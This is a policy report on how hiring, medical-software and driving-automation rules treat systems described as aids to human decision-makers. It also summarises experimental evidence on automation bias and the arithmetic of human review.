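The recruiter who clicks through 300 confirmations in an afternoon doesn't meet the second condition, so the rules still apply to the employer. If a trained recruiter reads each CV, the condition is met and the employer is outside the rules, even if the score strongly influences the result. California in effect treats proper review as enough to remove the risk. That is a reasonable policy if reviewers who have already seen a score of 23 out of 100 can still judge the CV on its merits.

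Many employers will not need to make this argument. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the rules apply only to businesses covered by the privacy law, which are those that have revenue above about 28 million dollars, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

Hiring tools also get lighter treatment when the rules do cover them. Businesses must normally let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a human reviewer, but this doesn't apply to a tool used only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that meets those conditions has less to gain from claiming that the rules don't cover its tool. It must still give applicants a notice before using the tool, explaining among other things whether the output is the sole factor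 in the decision and what role the human plays. That notice would be a useful record of the employer's claims about human review, but employers that rely on such claims to stay outside the rules don't have to write one.

### "Materially influence"

Colorado's test is the broadest of the four and has changed the most. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes the state's original AI Act of 2024 as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, but it never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and the new act starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

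The new test, in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is whether a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a negligible one, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same phrase, but the European Commission declined to treat it as a separate test.

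Colorado's proposed "non-de minimis" test is harder to meet than the "substantial factor" test in its 2024 law, though it sounds less demanding. *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, explains that under the 2024 law a system only had to assist a decision and be capable of altering it. Under the proposal, it must actually affect the result. A deployer could therefore argue that its recruiters would have rejected the same people anyway, which would have achieved little under the old definition.

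Colorado's lawmakers closed one loophole that the EU left open. Their definition of ADMT covers any technology, AI or not, that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce output that helps to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. A company therefore can't avoid the definition by wrapping a model in an ordinary sorting program and calling the product conventional software, the "reverse AI-washing" described earlier.

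### How small is "de minimis"?

The act leaves "de minimis" undefined, and the state's Attorney General may write rules to clarify the test. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two versions of the test for comment. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it doesn't become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it isn't "a substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if independent factors "played a significantly larger role".

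The two standards differ greatly in practice. Suppose an employer weights the software's score at 25% and the interview at 75%, and hires everyone whose total reaches 65. A candidate who scores 70 in the interview totals 62.5 if the software's score is 40, and 72.5 if it is 80, so the software's score determines whether this candidate is hired. That role is plainly not trivial, so Standard 1 would cover the software. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the software isn't covered because the interview counted for three times as much.

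Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis". One could argue for Standard 2 because the act already excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" in a separate clause, so "de minimis" must exclude something more. I find the ordinary meaning more persuasive, since legislators often repeat themselves, but a court might accept the argument for Standard 2.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that the Department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October, a choice the Chamber supported. Colorado's draft rules thus bring back the phrase "substantial factor", with a more demanding meaning than it had in 2024.

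The table applies the tests to an employer that uses the applicant scorer, ignoring the employer's location and size. No court has ruled on these cases, so the entries are judgements about how the tests' wording would apply.

| What the recruiter does | GDPR after SCHUFA | New York City | California | Colorado, October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the ranked list without opening a CV | Probably inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
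| Reviews each file properly, with the score counting for 60% | Unclear | Inside | Outside | Probably inside |
| Reviews each file properly, with the score counting for 25% | Probably outside | Outside | Outside | Arguable |
| Records a decision before seeing the score and keeps to it | Outside | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |

All of these laws still apply to the employer if the recruiter rubber-stamps the score and somebody can prove it. The tests differ most in the second row, where the recruiter's review is real but the score still carries the most weight.

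### Who has to prove it?

Both of Colorado's proposed standards included a presumption that does more to prevent avoidance than the definitions do. A score, ranking or recommendation is presumed to be a material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen the available data, and it is consistent with the outcome. The deployer then has to show otherwise. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers to expect any tool that ranks or scores people to be covered.

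Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software triggers the presumption, so an accurate tool is more likely to trigger it than an inaccurate one.

The rate at which decisions match a tool's score does not, alone, reliably show how much the score influences them. Suppose two lenders each have 100 applicants whom the software scores low. The first lender's officers would refuse 90 of them without seeing the score and 95 after seeing it. The second lender's officers would refuse 40 without the score and 85 with it. Decisions match the score more often at the first lender, but the score changed the net number of refusals by only 5 there, compared with 45 at the second.

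But the applicant sees only the refusal, and a regulator sees at most the scores and the outcomes. Only the lender can find out what its officers would have decided without the software, by having them record an independent judgement before the output is available. A presumption gives the lender a reason to do this, because Standard 1 listed such a record as a way to rebut it.

Standard 2, as proposed in August, was more lenient towards the deployer, which could cite an independent review of substantial other information, the reviewer's authority and understanding, and the outcome's consistency with that other information. Relying on consistency has the same flaw that Crenshaw finds in the presumption, but here it favours the deployer. A middling CV is consistent with both an interview and a rejection, so a recruiter who followed the score could afterwards cite the CV in support of either.

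According to Crenshaw, the October draft also accepts consistently applied hard cut-offs and "other contemporaneous evidence". A cut-off is a fair defence if it would have decided the case without the software, as when a college rejects every applicant below a fixed grade average. The word "contemporaneous" should exclude explanations that a company prepares only after someone complains.

### Would a broad test catch spreadsheets and search tools?

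Businesses argue that a low threshold would cover ordinary office software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Colorado in September that the state's definitions were broader than California's and the GDPR's and could apply to many routine business activities. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, objected that Standard 1 would treat nearly every model output involved in a credit decision as material, even when independent factors drove the result.

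Colorado's lawmakers had already answered much of this for spreadsheets and search. They excluded calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. They also excluded tools an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or route information for human review, and left "search" out of the definition of a consequential decision.

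These exclusions can themselves be exploited. An employer could put a scoring formula in a spreadsheet, have a recruiter look at the sorted column and claim the exclusion, although the same formula in a web application would count. A vendor could rename its applicant ranking "candidate search". That should fail, because the act clearly covers selecting people for jobs, but the vendor could at least point to a word in the statute. The exclusion for summaries is harder to exploit. Under both proposed standards, an "other inference" included any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion, so a program that summarises a CV as showing "limited leadership experience" has probably gone beyond summarising.

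The lenders' complaint is harder to dismiss, because a bank may run dozens of models on one application, and some will hardly matter. An exclusion for trivial factors covers those models, but it doesn't justify excluding a score that decides every close case.

### Lobbying over a few words

The influence test is an obvious target for lobbying because changing one adjective can exempt a whole product line. In July, the technology industry association CCIA asked Colorado to raise its threshold, citing California's "replace or substantially replace" as a model (CCIA, 2026). It also asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools don't trigger the act if a human retains full decision authority. This presumption would be much weaker than California's rule, where authority is only one of the three conditions, because a recruiter who clicks through confirmations without ever using that authority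 would still satisfy it.

SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked for a "meaningful human involvement" standard, arguing that the act did not distinguish a fully automated process from one where a reviewer considers the output and can override it. Under the act, a deployer must provide human review to a rejected applicant on request, to the extent commercially reasonable. SIFMA's proposal would instead make human review evidence that the deployer has no duties to the applicant under the act.

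The October draft moved closer to these requests by adopting Standard 2. AFSA had also complained that the evidence for rebutting the presumption assumed a human reviewer, when lenders often decide credit applications by documented policy rules. The draft now recognises hard cut-offs. The timing suggests that lobbying influenced the draft but doesn't prove it, because the Department had put forward both standards before the formal comments arrived.

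Crenshaw has since asked for further changes, including removing the consistency trigger and confirming that tools applying fixed human criteria are not covered. Granting the second request would partly reopen the "reverse AI-washing" route. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations instead asked for rules to close loopholes in the act. EPIC testified in October that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

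Workday's "controlling" factor wording would exclude more tools than any of these. A score that counts for 60% of a decision might not be controlling if an interviewer can override it, and one that counts for 25% certainly wouldn't be, even though it determines the outcome in borderline cases.

### What the vendor says still matters

Influence tests depend on how a deployer uses a tool, so the vendor's description should matter less under them than under the AI Act. Under Colorado's act, however, the description still affects the developer's duties. A developer must give deployers documentation only for uses where it marketed, configured, contracted or sold the tool to materially influence a consequential decision. If the scoring company sells its product as a general document ranker, it can argue that it owes the employer no documentation.

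The employer is still responsible for its own use of the tool. But a vendor that successfully disclaims hiring as a use can leave a rejected applicant with less information, even when everyone agrees that the software materially influenced the decision. After a rejection, the employer must explain how to request the tool's name and version and the sources of the personal data, but only to the extent that the developer gave it the necessary information.

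The Attorney General enforces the act, and rejected applicants can't sue under it. Crenshaw reports that the Department has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", although he complains that the promise isn't binding. The act also gives companies a right to cure, which lets them fix a violation before they are penalised. A deployer with a plausible claim that its tool only advises is therefore close to the situation in the bottom row of the earlier cost table, where the main penalty for being caught is having to comply.

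## How are medical software and driving systems classed as aids?

Most laws on automated decisions are too new to show how an advisory label holds up over time. Medical software and driving systems in the United States have a longer record. Both face lighter rules when a person is responsible for checking what the machine does, and manufacturers have described products as aids to that person for about a decade.

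### Software that advises a doctor

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and its manufacturer may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients, out of the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the Act's four criteria. Exempt software must meet all of them:

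- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional
- it enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

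The limits on data are the hardest to avoid by relabelling a program, because they depend on what the program takes in. The FDA treats a single blood-glucose result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream remains a device. A program that works from a radiologist's written report can be exempt, but one that measures a nodule on the scan cannot.

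To let doctors review the software's recommendations independently, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the program needs, how it reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease and describes how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline, so a specialist can check the match against the guideline.

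A machine-learning model is harder to check this way. Knowing that a model was right for nine patients in ten helps a doctor judge how far to trust it in general, but doesn't explain why it recommends surgery for a particular patient. The FDA wants developers to explain how the program's logic applied to the individual patient, but the methods it suggests, such as matching patients to guidelines, suit simpler programs better. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't address how newer products, such as AI chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria.

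The review criterion also depends on what the developer intends, unlike the SCHUFA test, which depends on what users do. Software would not lose its exemption just because a hospital's doctors accepted 98 of every 100 recommendations without opening the supporting material. After a public comment period, the health secretary can still return a software function to device regulation on finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

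### What the FDA stopped enforcing in 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read "recommendations" as requiring a list of options, so software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment counted as a device. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* attributes this reading to a concern that a single answer might cause automation bias where a list would not.

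That reading gave developers a reason to add weaker options to their lists of recommendations. If only one antibiotic suited a patient, a program that recommended it alone was classed as a device, but listing two poor alternatives beside it might avoid that classification. Covington notes that developers struggled to reconcile the rule with good clinical practice.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The table pairs functions that the FDA now leaves alone with similar ones that it still regulates.

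| Left alone since January 2026 | Still regulated |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking history and similar data | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Assigns a patient with chronic back pain to one course of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
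| Drafts a report, including a specific diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

As Covington notes, the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Single-answer software is still legally a device, and a later commissioner could resume enforcement without new legislation. The guidance also doesn't explain how developers should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate", and a company selling single-answer software has an incentive to conclude that its answer is the only appropriate one.

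Software for urgent decisions stays regulated under both versions. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis of a recommendation, and that time pressure makes automation bias worse. But it hasn't defined how urgent a decision must be, so a vendor could describe an alarm for deteriorating patients as a tool for planning ward rounds.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They call it unusual that the agency issued changes of this size without first asking for public comment.

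### Wellness products and disclaimers

Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers rather than professionals does not qualify for the exemption. A company selling to consumers can instead present its product as "general wellness", a category of low-risk products for healthy living that the FDA mostly does not regulate.

The FDA disputed such a label in a July 2025 warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, about a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool. The FDA said it was a medical device because estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

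Six months later the FDA relaxed its policy. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), it will not focus its oversight on wellness products that measure things such as blood glucose and blood pressure. A label that led to a warning in 2025 could therefore be acceptable in 2026 on a product with the same sensor.

JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that, even under the new policy, a product's labelling, claims or functions can each bring it under FDA oversight, for example if they refer to a disease or suggest clinical decision-making. A "not medical advice" disclaimer therefore offers only partial protection. If an app asks about symptoms, names a likely disease and suggests a dose, a disclaimer in small print is some evidence that the company doesn't intend the app for medical use, but the app's functions suggest that it does.

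A more promising tactic might be to market the app to doctors and ask users to tick a box to confirm they are health professionals. If the app met the other criteria, the company could then claim the exemption for professional tools, although an authority could object that the company knew who was really using it.

### The same program with a doctor added

The same program can be regulated as a device when a patient reads its output but unregulated when a doctor does. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price discuss this effect in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Yew and colleagues, who extend the idea to the AI Act, summarise the argument as saying that a company can sometimes get around device regulation by having a medical professional receive its technology's output.

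There is a reasonable case for treating software used by doctors differently from software used by patients. A doctor may know that the patient is pregnant or reacted badly to a drug last year, and can order another test before acting. Patients using the program at home usually can't do any of this. The exemption requires only that doctors be able to check the advice, and the disagreement is about whether they use what they know to do so. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians wrong recommendations.

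### The levels of driving automation

Regulators classify driving systems using six levels from the engineering body SAE International, starting at Level 0 for no automation. The definitions below come from the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
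|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Stays fully and continuously engaged in driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Stays fully and continuously engaged in driving |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits | Rides as a passenger within those limits |
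| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 count as driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. Two cars could drive the same route in the same way yet be classed differently because one manufacturer requires the driver to watch the road and the other doesn't.

Staying at Level 2 spares a manufacturer some duties. California, for example, requires a permit to test or deploy automated vehicles on public roads, but not to sell a car with a Level 2 system.

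The difference in federal crash reporting is smaller. Manufacturers of both driver-assistance and automated systems must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Only manufacturers of automated systems must also report crashes that lead to a tow-away, and file monthly reports on lesser property damage. If a car scrapes a parked van and does 1,500 dollars of damage, NHTSA gets a report only if the system was automated, although minor crashes like this could reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

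Under NHTSA's order, a system counts as automated even if a safety operator is sitting in the car. A prototype also counts if the company intends the finished version to be automated, so a company testing a robotaxi can't avoid the classification by calling it experimental.

The classification still causes mistakes. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated ones and automated systems as Level 2.

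### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla described its systems to regulators as Level 2 assistance while selling them under names that suggested the car could drive itself. It introduced "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD) in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). From May 2021, Tesla advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

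California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the case violated its right to free speech. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV, finding that Tesla's naming followed an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

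The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the California DMV instead permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

Tesla had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla had since stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension. Carscoops (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada.

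Tesla sued to overturn the finding anyway. According to MotorBiscuit, Tesla argues that nobody can buy one of its cars without seeing "clear and repeated statements" about the technology's limits. No ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

The DMV's case changed the names of Tesla's driving systems to match their legal class, but the cars remained at Level 2. The word "Supervised" also makes it easier for Tesla to argue that the driver was responsible. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, overselling a hiring tool could move it into a stricter class.

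### Were the drivers supervising?

NHTSA investigated Autopilot in about 2 million Teslas and closed the case in April 2024. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

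NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, so by the car's measure they were supervising. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. It also criticised the automatic steering for switching off when a driver corrected the car by hand, which could discourage people from intervening. Most competing systems had more modest names, with words like "assist", and NHTSA thought that "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. It did not measure the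 name's effect, which experiments on product names test more directly.

NHTSA's figures show that telling drivers to supervise wasn't enough, though they come only from crashes and so don't measure how often drivers were inattentive on trips that ended safely. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings, and NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked.

### Driving systems in late 2026

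Attention has since moved to FSD. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two open investigations. One covers 2.9 million cars and followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The other covers 3.2 million cars and concerns poor visibility. In the visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect conditions such as glare that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. A driver who relies on these alerts may then have no time to respond.

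Claims Journal also reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Tesla says both systems require "fully attentive" drivers.

Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 236 reported crashes in July 2026, a monthly record, and four of the crashes were fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more deaths in November. These counts don't establish that the systems caused the crashes. Under NHTSA's order, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if the driver tried unsuccessfully to turn it on. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the description of the crash confidential, so outsiders often can't work out what happened.

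Tesla has also begun to operate automated driving systems. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit of the car's safety certification the same day. A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) also concerns Model Y robotaxis with an automated driving system. The Model Y is now classed as driver assistance when its owner supervises it and as automated driving when it works as a robotaxi. The software may differ between the two uses, but the legal class still depends on who has to watch the road.

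### Who has to catch the mistake?

In both fields, labelling the system an aid shifts responsibility for catching errors from the manufacturer to the user. The doctor is responsible for spotting a bad recommendation, and the driver for noticing a lorry the car failed to detect. The manufacturer can then treat a missed error as the user's failure.

Sometimes the user is at fault. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that Texas prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter in July 2026 after the car hit a house and killed a woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Blaming inadequate supervision is less convincing when the manufacturer's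 design makes supervision difficult.

Medical and car regulators treat short review times in opposite ways. The FDA won't exempt software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, because it thinks a doctor wouldn't have time to review the prediction properly. A driver supervising a Level 2 system may have only a few seconds to react: in 50 of the 109 crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. If car regulators applied the FDA's reasoning, a driving system could hardly qualify for lighter treatment on the ground that a person was checking it.

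Level 2 driving systems remain subject to federal law on vehicle defects, so NHTSA could treat foreseeable inattention as a defect in Autopilot and not just a failing of its drivers. But the FDA does not regulate decision-support software as a device at all if it meets all four criteria, so an advisory label benefits a medical software company more than a carmaker.

### Do supervised systems bring benefits sooner?

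Manufacturers reply that a supervised system can help people years before an autonomous one is ready. This is easy to believe of simple medical tools. A program that warns a doctor about a known drug interaction can prevent harm, and the doctor can check the warning in a reference book. Requiring device review for every such program would delay useful products for little gain in safety.

As evidence, Tesla publishes the distance its cars travel per crash with and without Autopilot, usually counting only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA points out that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag, and that Tesla doesn't learn of every serious crash. These omissions matter less when comparing Teslas using Autopilot with Teslas not using it, since they affect both groups.

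A bigger problem is that people may use the system on safer roads. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars crash once every 5 million miles on motorways and once every million miles in towns, and that Autopilot makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on motorways, there would be 2.8 crashes in 10 million Autopilot miles. If only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, there would be 7.6 crashes in 10 million manual miles. Autopilot would appear almost three times as safe as manual driving, even though it prevented no crashes.

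A fair comparison would match the roads, weather, cars and drivers. Claims Journal reported in April 2026 that the NTSB had concluded that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety. It remains unclear whether better attention checks would change that result, or whether newer versions of FSD already have.

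## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

Calling a system an aid makes it safer only if the person it advises catches its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation (e.g. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) and later found it in medicine. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, mentions automation bias by name.

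The bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A doctor who prescribes a drug because the software recommends it, although the patient's notes record an allergy, makes a commission error. Overlooking the allergy because the software gave no warning is an omission error. Omission errors are easy to miss in hiring, because a recruiter who never opens the CVs at the bottom of a ranked list can lose a strong candidate without accepting a recommendation to reject anyone.

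People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of ignoring a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. The same reviewer can show both tendencies on different cases. Following advice that turns out to be wrong is not always a sign of bias. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and the reviewer can't check its answers, it is sensible to follow it, even though the reviewer will then accept the five wrong answers too.

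### Why people defer

The best-established explanation is that people have limited attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and concluded that people rely on machines uncritically because of how they divide that attention. Someone with several tasks puts less effort into the one a machine already seems to be handling.

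Workload should therefore make the bias worse, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors in these cases were larger under time pressure.

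A long run of correct outputs also builds trust and gives a reviewer little reason to keep checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

The last proposed cause is diffusion of responsibility. A reviewer may assume that the developer has tested the system thoroughly, while the developer relies on the reviewer to catch whatever the tests missed. Labelling the system as advisory could encourage both assumptions.

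### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, catches 30 of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the 900 correct outputs, which is 18 cases. That leaves 70 missed errors and 18 new ones, or 88 in total, so the review reduces the number of errors by only 12%.

More generally, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is

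e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

and review reduces errors only if c is greater than w(1 − e)/e. In the example, the reviewer has to catch 18 of the 100 errors just to break even. To halve the errors, 100(1 − c) + 18 must equal 50, so the reviewer has to catch 68% of them.

The table keeps the reviewer the same, with c at 30% and w at 2%, and changes the AI.

| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors after review | Catch rate needed to break even | Catch rate needed to halve the errors |
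|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 156 | 8% | 58% |
| 100 | 88 | 18% | 68% |
| 50 | 54 | 38% | 88% |
| 20 | 33.6 | 98% | impossible |

The same reviewer makes the results worse with the more accurate systems in the bottom two rows. This result depends heavily on w. If reviewers become more reluctant to overrule a better system and wrongly reverse only 0.2% of its correct outputs, they break even in the bottom row by catching 10% of the errors.

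Error counts are also a crude measure because some errors matter more than others. A benefits office might accept several unnecessary payments to prevent one wrongful refusal. But a company that claims human review makes its system safe should be able to estimate both c and w, and most experiments provide more information about c than about w.

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

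The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the planted errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap between the groups in those cases was about twice the average gap. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so not all of them looked at the advice.

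The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, not with no advice. Other experiments have also tested people without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below what people achieved unaided.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, which used errors that an AI actually made. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw answers from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical texts, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong.

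In 48 of those decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of them. Chanda and colleagues reasonably say that this isn't indiscriminate deference, because the physicians resisted wrong advice almost two times in three.

Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been harder to reject for other reasons. Still, the FDA's exemption for decision-support software assumes that doctors are safer when they can review the basis of a recommendation, and this result suggests that a plausible but misleading basis might do more harm than none.

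Older work is consistent with this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

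| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly the catch rate c from the arithmetic above. Even the most experienced radiologists fell well short of 68%. But the researchers invented the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 12 times in 40 would probably soon lose its users' trust, so these figures may have little bearing on ordinary practice.

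### Confidence, deadlines and rewards

The same pattern appears outside medicine. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. Compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 31% when the chatbot was wrong.

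Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that access to the chatbot made participants more confident, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on reviewers to ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure.

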